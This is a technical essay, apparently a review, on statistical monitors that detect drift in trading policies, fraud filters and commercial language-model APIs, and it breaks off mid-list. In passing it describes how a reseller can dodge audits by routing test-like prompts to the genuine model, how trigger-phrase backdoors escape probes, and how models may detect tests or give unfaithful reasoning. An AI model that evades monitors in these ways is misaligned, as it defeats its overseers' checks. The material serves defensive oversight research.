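z = η − θc, cut off at −1.5 and +1.5

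The cutoff is the desk's position limit, and θ is the strength of the reaction to cost. For the first 300 periods θ is 0.2, so a cost one unit above average lowers z by 0.2. From period 300 onward θ is 1.2.

A control that checks for breaches of the position limit finds nothing, since the policy never exceeds it. The average trade is zero before and after. Profit need not fall either, and by its own objective the more reactive policy may look better. The covariance between cost and trade, on the other hand, goes from −0.20 to −0.90. (It would reach −1.20 without the limit, which cuts off about a quarter of the trades after the change.)

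### Why regret cannot exceed the covariance

Aldridge and Krawciw use the covariance because it is related to *regret*, the loss from deciding on an estimated cost instead of the true one. The argument applies only to policies that solve an optimisation problem, as the trading rule does. It picks the z within the limit that minimises cz + (z − η)²/(2θ). The first term is the trading cost, and the second penalises distance from η, the size that the other inputs favour. More generally, let π(c) be the choice that minimises cz + h(z), where h(z) is the rest of the objective.

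Write μ for the average cost, ẑ = π(μ) for the decision based on the average, and z = π(c) for the decision based on the realised cost. The loss from using ẑ is

ℓ = [cẑ + h(ẑ)] − [cz + h(z)]

This cannot be negative, because z is the best choice at cost c. But ẑ is the best choice at cost μ, so μẑ + h(ẑ) ≤ μz + h(z), and therefore h(ẑ) − h(z) ≤ μ(z − ẑ). Substituting this into the loss gives

0 ≤ ℓ ≤ −(c − μ)(z − ẑ)

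Since ẑ does not depend on c, averaging the right-hand side over costs gives −Cov(c, z), so average regret lies between zero and −Cov(c, z). When the policy also uses other inputs, ẑ varies with them, and the averaging step requires ẑ to be uncorrelated with the cost. The two are uncorrelated in the simulation, but an institution would have to check this on real data.

Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, replaces the bound with an exact formula. Let the cost move gradually from μ to c, and let u be the fraction of the way it has travelled. Then

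ℓ = −∫₀¹ (c − μ) [π(μ + u(c − μ)) − π(μ)] du

To see why, let V(c) be the lowest achievable total when each unit costs c. As c rises, V rises at rate π(c), the number of units the policy chooses. Integrating this rate from μ to c gives V(c) = V(μ) + (c − μ)∫₀¹ π(μ + u(c − μ)) du. Keeping the old decision gives a total of V(μ) + (c − μ)ẑ, and the difference between the two is the formula above. The derivation doesn't require the decision to change smoothly, so it also covers filters that switch abruptly between approving and declining.

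The integral has a simple geometric meaning. Plot how far the decision has moved against u. The covariance term is the area of a rectangle whose height is the final movement, while regret is the area under the curve. For an *affine* rule, one whose decision is a linear function of the cost plus a constant, the curve is a straight line and the area is a triangle. Regret is then exactly half of the covariance in absolute value:

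Regret = −½ Cov(c, z)

Under the validated trading policy, if the cost is one unit above average, reducing z by 0.2 saves 0.2 in trading cost but adds a penalty of 0.2²/0.4 = 0.1. The net saving is 0.1, half of the covariance term. After the change, many decisions reach the position limit partway along the path, so the curve rises and then flattens, and the area under it is more than half of the rectangle. Average regret is 0.53 and the covariance bound is 0.90, so halving the covariance would understate regret by about 14%.

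### Alarms after 7 and 55 steps

Aldridge and Krawciw compute the statistic in two ways over a trailing window of 20 steps. The passive monitor computes half the sample covariance between logged costs and trades. The replay monitor reruns the decision rule at intermediate costs, with the other inputs held fixed, and evaluates the integral. Each monitor's trigger level is the mean of its statistic over steps 20 to 199 plus four standard deviations. Neither monitor raised a false alarm during steps 200 to 299, the period used to check for them.

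| | Replay | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Mean before the change | 0.107 | 0.128 |
| Mean after the change | 0.502 | 0.413 |
| Trigger level | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| First alarm | step 307 | step 355 |
| Detection delay | 7 steps | 55 steps |

These results come from a single simulated run, and the averages exclude windows that straddle the change. The passive monitor's mean after the change, 0.413, is below its trigger level of 0.445, so it could raise an alarm only after an upward fluctuation. Much of its noise comes from η. Over 20 steps, the chance covariance between costs and unrelated inputs has a standard deviation of about 0.11, which is large compared with the validated policy's true value of 0.20. Replay removes this noise by comparing each decision with the one the same policy would have made at a different cost but with the same η.

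A log of costs and trades holds enough evidence for fast detection. With η hidden, the information rate of this change is about 1.4 per step, so the delay formula gives roughly 10 steps at an average run length of one million. Most of the 55-step delay comes from the choice of statistic and limit. To reach 10 steps with the likelihood ratio, an operator would have to know both policies in advance. A cruder alternative is to monitor the variance of the trades, since their standard deviation nearly doubles, from 0.54 to 1.01. With the same window and the same four-standard-deviation rule, this monitor would typically cross its limit about 10 steps after the change. Aldridge and Krawciw don't make this comparison. The variance would also rise if η became more volatile, so an alarm would be less useful for identifying the cause.

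Drift in the other direction is harder to catch. Aldridge and Krawciw cite work by Dou and colleagues in which trading agents learn to collude by reacting too little to information, and they recommend a lower limit as well as an upper one for this case. The lower limit would not help in their example, because four standard deviations below the replay monitor's validated mean is about −0.04, and regret cannot be negative. A policy that stopped reacting to cost would have a regret of zero and would never set off that alarm.

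### The earlier claim that regret equals covariance

The bound corrects an earlier, stronger claim. *Regret Equals Covariance* (Aldridge, May 2026) gives regret as −Cov − R, where Cov is the covariance and R = μ(E[π(c)] − π(μ)) is a residual, and a September revision keeps this claim. The residual is zero for affine rules, so their regret would equal −Cov. The November paper, *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, gives half that amount.

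The two papers define loss differently. The May formula includes the cost term cz but leaves out h. In the trading example, it would include the 0.2 saved on costs but not the 0.1 penalty for trading a less suitable amount, which doubles the calculated value of knowing the cost. Restricting the May result to problems without h does not rescue it, because the November paper proves that an affine rule for such a problem cannot vary with cost at all, at least when costs can vary in every direction, so both regret and covariance are zero.

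Both papers include the example of a buyer who can take any amount between 0 and 1 of something whose cost is uniform between −2 and 1, where a negative cost is a gain. The average cost is −½, so a buyer who knows only the average takes the full unit. Knowing the true cost would change the decision only when the cost is positive, which happens a third of the time and saves an average of ½ when it does. Regret is therefore 1/6, and minus the covariance is 1/3. The September revision adds the residual where its own formula subtracts it, and so gets 1/2, which is larger than the upper bound. *Optimizing Regret* (Aldridge, 2026), a July follow-up, starts from the claim that expected regret equals the covariance for any policy in a linear problem, which the example also contradicts.

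The simulations support the November version. The revised May paper reports covariances with absolute values of 701 and 7.7 for two problems with measured regrets of 606 and 5.3, respectively. The covariance is larger in both, as an upper bound should be. In the November paper, Aldridge tested seven classes of problem with eight cost distributions each. The ratio of regret to covariance was 0.500 for the affine problems and ranged from 0.38 to nearly 1 for the others.

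The factor of two makes no difference to a passive alarm. Doubling a statistic also doubles its mean, standard deviation and trigger level, so the alarm fires at the same step. The factor matters when someone reads the statistic as an amount of money, and when the shape of the policy's response changes, because the ratio of regret to covariance also changes. This ratio is the most useful statistic in the next example.

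### A fraud filter that shifts declines between customers

In Aldridge and Krawciw's fraud simulation, a retrained filter raises wrongful declines in one customer segment from 11% to 25% while the bank resets the cutoff to hold the overall decline rate constant. The simulation runs for 500 batches of 1,000 payments, with the retrain at batch 300. About 4% of payments are fraudulent, and 30% come from the segment. Together, the retrain and the new cutoff double the estimated odds of fraud for customers in the segment and cut them by about 40% for everyone else.

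To apply the identity, we treat declining a payment as the decision and its net cost as c. Declining costs 0.1 if the payment is legitimate and −1 if it is fraudulent, since it avoids a loss of 1. If the filter estimates a fraud probability of p, it predicts a cost of 0.1 − 1.1p and declines when this is negative. A correct decision adds nothing to regret or to the covariance term. For a wrong decision, regret is the mistake's cost in the cost table, and the covariance term is the size of the error in the predicted cost.

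| Wrong decision | Estimated fraud probability | Regret | Covariance term | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate payment declined, close call | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Legitimate payment declined with confidence | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Fraud approved | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.96 |

A confident wrongful decline adds the same regret as a borderline one but three times as much to the covariance term. If retraining makes the filter's mistakes more confident, the ratio of total regret to total covariance falls, even when the number of mistakes stays the same.

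Aldridge and Krawciw computed the ratio over the last 20 batches and set the trigger level three standard deviations below its validated mean. They applied the same rule to four other statistics, but with limits above the mean. The last column below follows from their figures.

| Statistic | Validated mean | Mean after drift | Trigger level | First alarm | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
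| Regret-to-covariance ratio | 0.769 | 0.745 | 0.751 | 13 batches | −4.0 |
| Covariance term | 0.0435 | 0.0464 | 0.0471 | 19 batches | +2.4 |
| Total regret | 0.0334 | 0.0346 | 0.0368 | never | +1.1 |
| Overall decline rate | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.130 | never | 0 |
| Fraud loss | 0.0227 | 0.0238 | 0.0258 | never | +1.1 |

"Never" means not within the 200 batches after the retrain. Only the ratio moved past its limit on average. The covariance term settled short of its limit, so only a fluctuation could push it past, as with the passive trading monitor.

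Total regret barely changes when wrongful declines shift from one group of customers to another, because each one adds 0.1 regardless of the customer. Missed fraud also makes up about two thirds of total regret, and its random variation obscures small changes in the rest. This variation affects the ratio less. A batch with unusually many missed frauds adds almost equal amounts to regret and to the covariance term, so much of the effect cancels. The confident wrongful declines add mostly to the covariance term, so they change the ratio.

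The ratio also fell in a route-planning benchmark in Aldridge's November paper, where a simple model predicts travel costs. As the true costs moved further from the model's assumptions, the simple model's ratio fell from 0.71 to 0.41. A predictor with the correct form stayed at 0.52 or higher. Aldridge tentatively suggests that biased errors raise the covariance without a matching rise in loss.

After an alarm, the bank can compute the ratio for any group of payments. In the affected segment it falls from 0.77 to 0.58, and among other customers it rises to 0.87. The monitor's main advantage is that it can raise the alarm without a list of suspect segments, but this makes it slower. If the log recorded the segment, the decline rates of legitimate customers in the two groups would have an information rate of about 0.038 per payment. At an average run length of one million, the delay formula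 then gives a delay of about 360 payments, or about 480 if the monitor had to search 100 candidate segments, compared with 13,000 for the ratio.

The 13-batch delay also leaves out the wait for chargebacks, because the simulation supplies the true label for every payment. A real bank would often not learn that a decline was wrong, since a declined payment never produces a chargeback. The payment and trading examples are both synthetic, with one abrupt change each, and Aldridge and Krawciw have not tested the monitors on production data. The examples show that an institution can compute these statistics and that the statistics respond to the simulated changes. They are weaker evidence about gradual drift or real vendors' updates.

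### How offsetting changes disappear

The overall decline rate failed in the fraud example for a reason that applies to every aggregate. If group g makes up a share q_g of payments and its decline rate changes by δ_g, the overall rate changes by

Σ_g q_g δ_g

The overall decline rate stays the same whenever the changes in the groups' decline rates, weighted by each group's share of applications, sum to zero. With 50 groups, the decline rates can change in 49 independent directions without changing the overall rate. A bank that holds the overall rate fixed after every retrain therefore can't use it to detect drift.

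The covariance statistics are also aggregates, so changes in different assets can cancel out. Suppose a policy trades two assets whose costs are independent and have equal variance, and it reacts to each cost with strength 0.2. An update then raises one reaction to 0.4 and removes the other. As long as no position limit binds, total covariance and total regret stay the same, so even a monitor with replay access can't detect the update from these totals. Computing the covariance separately for each asset would reveal both changes.

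## Replaying and probing the policy

In the trading example, Aldridge and Krawciw cut the detection delay from 55 steps to 7 by replaying decisions, without access to the model's weights. *Replay* means rerunning the decision rule on altered inputs while holding everything else fixed, so the institution needs a working copy of the rule. A *probe* is a fixed test input that the institution repeatedly sends to the live system. Probing requires only sending requests and keeping a record of earlier answers, so it also works for vendor-hosted models.

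### Why the inputs cancel

Suppose each answer gets a numerical score. Let m(x) be the old policy's average score on input x, δ(x) the amount by which an update changes that average, and e₀ and e₁ the random variation in the old and new answers. A passive monitor compares the new policy on one input, x′, with the old policy on another, x. A paired comparison uses x both times:

Different inputs: [m(x′) + δ(x′) + e₁] − [m(x) + e₀] = δ(x′) + [m(x′) − m(x)] + e₁ − e₀

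Same input: [m(x) + δ(x) + e₁] − [m(x) + e₀] = δ(x) + e₁ − e₀

The second line does not contain m(x). Suppose average scores vary between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.3, answers to the same input vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the update raises every score by 0.05. The variance of one comparison is 0.20 with different inputs and 0.02 with the same input. For the average change to be three times its standard error, the monitor needs 720 comparisons with different inputs or 72 with the same input.

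Pairing also separates policy drift from environment shift. If customers start sending different requests, the term m(x′) − m(x) changes, but the paired difference doesn't, because the monitor fixes the input.

The error rates e₀ and e₁ are zero for a deterministic fraud filter, but some noise remains with a language model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured this noise by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. Most of it came from variability in the model's answers and little from the AI judge that scored them, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would.

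### A betting test for changes in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turn the paired comparison into a betting game. The steps are:

1. Send the next prompt to both the validated model and the current one.
2. Score both answers from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. Call the old model's score b and the current model's score b′.
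3. Bet on the difference. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, maps each score to a number between −½ and ½. It gives higher numbers to scores that look typical of the validated model. The bet pays 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) for each unit staked.
4. Multiply the accumulated wealth, which starts at 1, by that payout.
5. Stop and report a change if the wealth has reached 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. For α = 0.05 the limit is 20.
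6. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and take the next prompt.

If the model hasn't changed, b and b′ have the same distribution, so φ(b) − φ(b′) averages zero for any φ and the bets don't make money on average. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. If the distribution of scores has changed, the network can learn a profitable bet.

For example, suppose the share of toxic answers rises from 5% to 15%, and φ is +0.2 for a clean answer and −0.2 for a toxic one. The wealth grows by a factor of 1.4 when only the new answer is toxic and shrinks by a factor of 0.6 when only the old one is. If the two answers to each prompt are independent, the logarithm of the wealth rises on average by

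0.1425 × ln 1.4 + 0.0425 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.026 per prompt

and reaches ln 20, about 3.0, after roughly 114 prompts. If the prompts that drew toxic answers from the old model also draw them from the new one, the losing case never happens and 89 prompts are enough. In practice, the network also needs some prompts to learn φ.

An operator may want to ignore small changes. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between two score distributions as the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce. To tolerate a distance of ε, they divide each payout by e^ε. A change within the tolerance then gives an average payout of at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the wealth again does not grow on average.

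They tried the test on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on unsafe answers to remove its safety training and saved ten versions along the way. They then compared each version with the original on up to 2,000 prompts and repeated the comparison 48 times, with the tolerance set to zero and α = 0.05. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for versions further from the original.

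To check for false alarms, they compared each original model with itself in 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. The betting test raised one false alarm for Llama 3 and none for Gemma or Mistral. A standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, repeated every 25 prompts, raised two for Llama 3, two for Gemma and none for Mistral. A difference of one or two runs is weak evidence, so the betting test's mathematical guarantee is a better reason to prefer it.

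Detection depends heavily on the choice of tolerance. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and one of the resulting versions became more toxic than a version tuned to refuse fewer requests. With ε = 0.0038, the distance that changing only the sampling settings produces, the test detected all five versions in every run. Detection rates fell sharply at the highest tolerances.

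In a translation experiment, they set the tolerance ε to the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from a stronger translation model, Aya-23-8B, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. With larger versions of both models, it found no difference in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although the average translation score was 0.079 for Llama 3 and 0.123 for Aya. The worked examples had raised the larger Llama's score to 0.121, so the tolerance allowed an improvement almost as large as the gap between the two models. A tolerance set this way also allows harmful changes of similar size.

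The test can also miss opposite changes in toxicity for different groups, because φ receives the scores without the prompts. These changes can cancel, as they did in the bank's overall decline rate, even though both versions received every prompt. Giving φ the prompts as well would let it detect them.

### Reading the probabilities of one token

Behavioural tests need a score for each behaviour of interest. A cheaper approach is to look for any change in the model. A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some vendors return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token of output, and record these log probabilities.

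An unchanged model doesn't return exactly the same values each time. A vendor processes requests in batches and on different machines, and both affect the rounding in the calculation. The method therefore treats the returned values as random draws. It takes N responses from each period, averages the log probability of each token within each period, and computes

S = average over tokens of |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|

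To test whether S is large, the monitor repeatedly shuffles all 2N responses into two random groups and recomputes S each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as its original value, and a small p-value indicates a change.

Chauvin and colleagues also built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 slightly altered versions of a model. It fine-tunes some versions for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step, and in others it deletes a fraction of the weights or adds random noise to them. The team applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for 290 versions in total, and compared log-probability tracking with two existing methods. The accuracy figure below is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a changed model gets a higher value of the statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5.

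| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Share of correct answers to 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume the monitor samples each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap considerably, so the advantage in average accuracy is uncertain, but their costs differ by a factor of more than 2,000. The smallest change the method reliably detected was a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. It had more trouble with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

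Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. No provider confirmed any particular change. Two providers they contacted declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. The field results therefore show that the outputs shifted, but they can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate.

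The main practical obstacle is access. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to commercial models, returned log probabilities.

### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that detects changes from output tokens alone, without log probabilities. It relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the answer.

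The *temperature* T controls how randomly a model picks among tokens. If the model's internal scores for the top two tokens differ by Δ, and all others are far behind, it picks the leader with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T))

At a low temperature, the model almost always picks the leader unless the two are nearly tied. If an update shifts the gap by a small amount d, the information rate is approximately

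I ≈ p(1 − p)(d/T)²/2 per request

With an exact tie, p(1 − p) stays at ¼ while d/T grows as the temperature falls, so the sensitivity increases without limit. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than (d/T)² grows, and the information rate goes to zero. For an update that shifts the gap by 0.01, the rates are:

| Gap before the update | T = 1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (border input) | 0.000013 | 0.11 |
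| 0.5 | 0.000012 | practically zero |

The approximation no longer holds for the 0.11, so that figure comes from the exact divergence. At the lower temperature, the update changes a 50–50 choice to 73–27 for the borderline prompt, while the other prompt still gives the same answer.

Exact ties are fairly common in practice because of limited numerical precision and small fluctuations between requests, though in theory they should be extremely rare. To find them, B3IT sends many very short prompts, three times each, at temperature zero and keeps the prompts that don't return the same token every time. It then collects 50 reference answers for each prompt it kept. The simplest version of the method reports a change if a token appears in the new answers but not in the reference answers, or the reverse.

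That simple rule is unreliable with small samples. If two tokens are equally likely and nothing has changed, three new answers will all match a quarter of the time, and the rule will then raise a false alarm. For the benchmark, Chauvin and colleagues instead measured the distance between the new token frequencies and the reference frequencies, and averaged that distance over five prompts.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.9 at $2.2 a year. The best competing method that used only output text reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. For a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's accuracy was 0.87. Log-probability tracking was slightly more accurate overall, but its $0.14 cost is not directly comparable because it covers one request an hour, while B3IT's $2.2 covers fifteen.

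The method doesn't work everywhere, as Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on only 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. On two others, the first generated tokens weren't visible because the model reasons before answering and the vendor doesn't return the reasoning. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight shifts that lasted at least four days. The provider's public change log confirmed one, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had started going to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

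### Changes that the probes do not reach

A set of probes can miss any change that affects only other inputs. If a change affects a share q of possible inputs and the monitor draws n probes at random, the probability that none of them is affected is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.1% and 500 probes, this is 61%. A 95% chance of including at least one affected input requires about 3,000 probes. Sending the same 500 probes every day doesn't improve the odds.

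Rewording a question adds less coverage than the number of probes suggests. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interested behaviour in six versions each, but treated only the 30 questions as independent because answers to different versions of a question tend to agree. Combining results across kinds of behaviour can also hide a change that the probes detected. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds, the overall score didn't change, although two of the seven shifted clearly.

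Backdoors are the extreme case, because a model that misbehaves only after a particular phrase will almost never do so on ordinary prompts. Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed to find such isolated changes. Log-probability tracking and B3IT might still detect the fine-tuning that installed the backdoor, because training on one topic usually alters the weights that process every other prompt, including "x". They would miss a change outside the weights that leaves the response to "x" the same, such as a filter for one type of request or a rule that sends only long requests to a cheaper model. They can also miss a change that affects every answer if it starts after the first token, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

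In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) study resellers that may secretly substitute a cheaper model. They ask the model simple questions, such as choosing a number from a list, and compare its answer frequencies with those from a trusted source. With five such questions and 250 requests, they detected most complete substitutions among 16 models. They estimated a cost of $0.003 to $0.048 per audit for the four models they priced. But a reseller can inspect incoming prompts and send the ones that look like audit questions to the genuine model. Fixed questions are especially easy to recognise, so an auditor has reason to vary them and keep them secret.

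### Changes around an unchanged model

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses the term *version drift* for cases where the provider changes how it delivers a model but not the model itself. The institution's own software can change too. Suppose a bank builds an agent from a vendor's model, a system prompt and several tools, but sends its hourly probe directly to the vendor. If a colleague edits the system prompt or removes a tool, the probe won't detect the change because it bypasses both.

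Sending probes through the complete agent covers these parts but makes the alarm less specific. Miao and colleagues found that overriding the system prompt or other settings could make their audit reject an endpoint that was still serving the right model. They add that an outside test alone can't distinguish a new model from a change in retrieval or tools. Running the same probes on both the bare model and the complete agent narrows the possibilities. If only the agent's answers change, the cause is probably in the bank's own software.

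Memory also makes an agent harder to probe. A probe in a new session tests the agent without the notes it has built up in use, while a probe in a live session may add to those notes and change later behaviour. Probing a copy of the agent with its current memory avoids both problems, as long as the copy can't send real payments or orders through its tools.

Probe results also depend on the model's operating settings. Kaplan fine-tuned a model that reasons before it answers on medical advice, varying how much of the advice was harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the share rose. Kaplan used two small models and induced the drift deliberately, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Still, an institution that probes a model with reasoning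 on and later turns reasoning off to save money would be relying on results for a different policy.

A system may also respond differently when it detects a test. Kaplan found no sign that this affected his results, but he could not rule it out, and he cites recent evidence that models can often detect tests.

### Alarms without a change in behaviour

The most sensitive probes, by contrast, can react to changes too small to matter. One step of fine-tuning on an ordinary conversation is enough to set off log-probability tracking, yet it would rarely change a decision that a bank cares about. New hardware or software can also shift the probabilities slightly. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the model splits text.

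They argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, whatever its cause, because it can affect reproducibility. That position makes sense for an auditor who must check whether the certified model is still in service. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, a silent update can leave compliance documents describing a different model from the one customers use. But for a bank, a shift in the probability of one token after "x" is weak evidence of whether its agent still makes acceptable decisions. The field study found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so a bank that relied on 20 endpoints could expect about 17 alarms a year.

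Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method as a cheap first check that triggers a more thorough investigation. The bank could follow each alarm with a behavioural test on the kinds of cases it handles, with a tolerance for differences that don't matter. It would have to collect the baseline answers in advance, because the old model may no longer be available when the alarm goes off.

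## The validated calibration period

Like a behavioural test, a passive monitor needs a record of normal behaviour from before the change. This record comes from the *calibration period*, a stretch of operation that the institution has checked and accepted. It gives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the monitor's statistic, which set the trigger level, often at μ + kσ. Aldridge and Krawciw set the multiplier k at 4 for the trading policy and 3 for the fraud filter; the choice depends on how harmful false and late alarms are. Some sequential rules need no separate baseline period, but when a monitor uses one, an error in μ or σ affects every later comparison.

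### What validation has to establish

A monitor compares a system with its own past, so it can't detect a fault that has been there from the start. Aldridge and Krawciw illustrate this with a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 a passenger, Jake Moffatt, asked it about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but linked to a policy page that ruled out such claims. Moffatt paid full fare, and Air Canada refused him a refund. A tribunal in British Columbia later ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

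The source material had probably contradicted the policy page since launch, so the chatbot's behaviour never drifted. A monitor calibrated on its first months would have treated the wrong answer as normal and raised no alarm while the chatbot kept giving it. Aldridge and Krawciw conclude that the case called for a review before launch, because a drift monitor reports a flawed policy as stable just as readily as a sound one.

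The fraud filter could have had the same problem. If the bank had started monitoring only after the retrain that raised wrongful declines in one customer segment to 25%, the regret-to-covariance ratio would have had a baseline mean of 0.745, a spread of about 0.006, and a lower trigger at about 0.727. The unfair filter's ratio would have stayed above that trigger indefinitely. If the bank had then repaired the filter, the ratio would have returned to 0.769, four standard deviations above the baseline, and a monitor that also had an upper limit would have raised an alarm at the repair.

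Validation therefore requires a judgement that the behaviour is acceptable, as well as evidence that it is steady. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose four conditions for a language-model agent's baseline. Their monitor works on reasoning traces, the text the agent writes before it acts.

- The test prompts cover the agent's documented tasks, including edge cases and adversarial inputs.
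- The traces vary by no more than a set amount.
- There are at least 500 traces for the agents with the highest risk, and fewer for the others.
- Human validators have marked at least 10% of the traces as acceptable reasoning.

Air Canada's chatbot could easily have met the conditions on variation and sample size, since a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time. To catch the error, the test set needed a bereavement question, and a reviewer needed to compare the answer with the fare policy. A random 10% sample might not include such a question. If 5 of 500 traces are bad, a random sample of 50 contains none of them about 60% of the time. Reviewers do better to read every trace on subjects where a wrong answer is expensive and to sample the rest. They should also check the agent's actions because, as Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge, a model's stated reasoning does not always accurately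 describe how it reached its output.

The bank's cost table also needs checking, because the fraud monitor uses it to measure regret. The table sets the cost of a wrongful decline at a tenth of the cost of a missed fraud. If the real harm is closer to half, the monitor gives too little weight to changes that hurt legitimate customers. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore want an independent team to review the table before the bank sets any trigger level.

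### Estimation error in the trigger level

Even when the behaviour is acceptable, a short calibration period gives only rough estimates of the mean and the spread. The trading monitor calibrates on steps 20 to 199, which yield 180 values of a statistic computed over 20-step windows. Neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 steps, so the 180 values contain about as much information as nine separate windows. For n independent normal values, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is roughly

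σ/√(2(n − 1))

which is σ/4 when n is 9. The estimated spread is therefore uncertain by roughly a quarter, and the trigger formula multiplies that error by k = 4.

Because the data are synthetic, it is possible to work out where the passive trigger should have been. Under the validated policy, the passive statistic (half the size of the covariance between costs and trades) has an expected value of 0.095 in a 20-step window, slightly below the long-run 0.10 because the calculation divides by 20 instead of 19. Chance covariance between the costs and the policy's other inputs contributes a standard deviation of 0.0545, and variation in the costs themselves contributes 0.0308. Together they give

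√(0.0545² + 0.0308²) ≈ 0.063

and the trigger should be about

0.095 + 4 × 0.063 ≈ 0.35

In the published run, the trigger was 0.445. The mean over the validated windows was 0.128. If the mean over the calibration steps was similar, the estimated spread was about 0.079, which is about a quarter too large. An error of that size is ordinary with nine windows' worth of data. The overestimated mean accounts for about a third of the excess in the trigger, and the overestimated spread accounts for the rest.

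The resulting trigger was almost exactly 0.45, the level the statistic reaches in the long run after the change, which accounts for the 55-step delay. With a trigger of 0.35, most windows after the change would have exceeded it. When Aldridge and Krawciw repeated the simulation 30 times with different random numbers, the passive monitor had a mean delay of 16.3 steps. The replay monitor averaged 5.5 steps, close to the 7 in the published run. The published run therefore makes the passive monitor look more than three times as slow as it is on average.

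When the estimates are too low, the monitor raises more false alarms. Under the validated policy, the replay statistic is proportional to the sample variance of the costs, so its distribution is known. If the limit were set four standard deviations above the mean using the true mean and spread, about 1 window in 1,000 would exceed it. (The figure for a normal distribution is about 1 in 30,000, but sample variances have a longer upper tail.) In the 30 simulated runs, about 1 window in 100 exceeded the estimated limit. This tenfold difference is rough because exceedances come in clusters, but it suggests that estimation error causes most of this monitor's false alarms.

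Aldridge and Krawciw measured those false alarms on steps 200 to 299, a *hold-out* stretch of validated operation not used to set the trigger. Testing on the calibration data would have been much too lenient. For example, none of nine independent values can lie more than 2.7 standard deviations above the group's own mean, so a four-standard-deviation limit could never raise a false alarm on them.

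The hold-out test is also weak when the hold-out is short. One hundred steps contain only five separate windows, so a trigger so low that 1 window in 10 exceeds it would still pass about 59% of the time. A hold-out also can't show that a trigger is too high. The passive trigger of 0.445 passed without a false alarm. To check whether a trigger is too high, the institution can feed the monitor data from a deliberately altered policy and measure how long the alarm takes.

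Statisticians have studied the same problem in factory control charts. Jensen and colleagues point out in *Effects of parameter estimation on control chart properties* (2006) that many evaluations of control charts assume the normal mean and spread are known, although estimating them affects performance. In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) give an example using Page's chart, which adds up evidence over successive observations. The observations are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the trigger would give an average run length of 100 if the operator knew the true mean. The operator instead uses the average of n past observations. They found that the run length still varied substantially when n was 1,000.

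A standard approximation shows the size of the effect when the estimated mean is off by one standard error, which about a third of estimates exceed:

| Past observations | Run length, mean estimated too low | Run length, mean estimated too high |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 43 | 272 |
| 100 | 64 | 162 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 116 |

Gandy and Kvaløy show that correcting the trigger so that the run length averages 100 over all possible estimates makes matters slightly worse for an unlucky operator. A few very long run lengths raise the average (64 and 162 average to 113), so the correction lowers the trigger and makes short run lengths more common. An institution usually calibrates only once, so an average over all possible calibrations is of little use to it.

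They propose a guarantee for the individual calibration, based on the *bootstrap*, which means drawing artificial data sets from the real one:

1. Estimate the normal distribution of the data from the calibration period, and treat that estimate as the truth for the moment.
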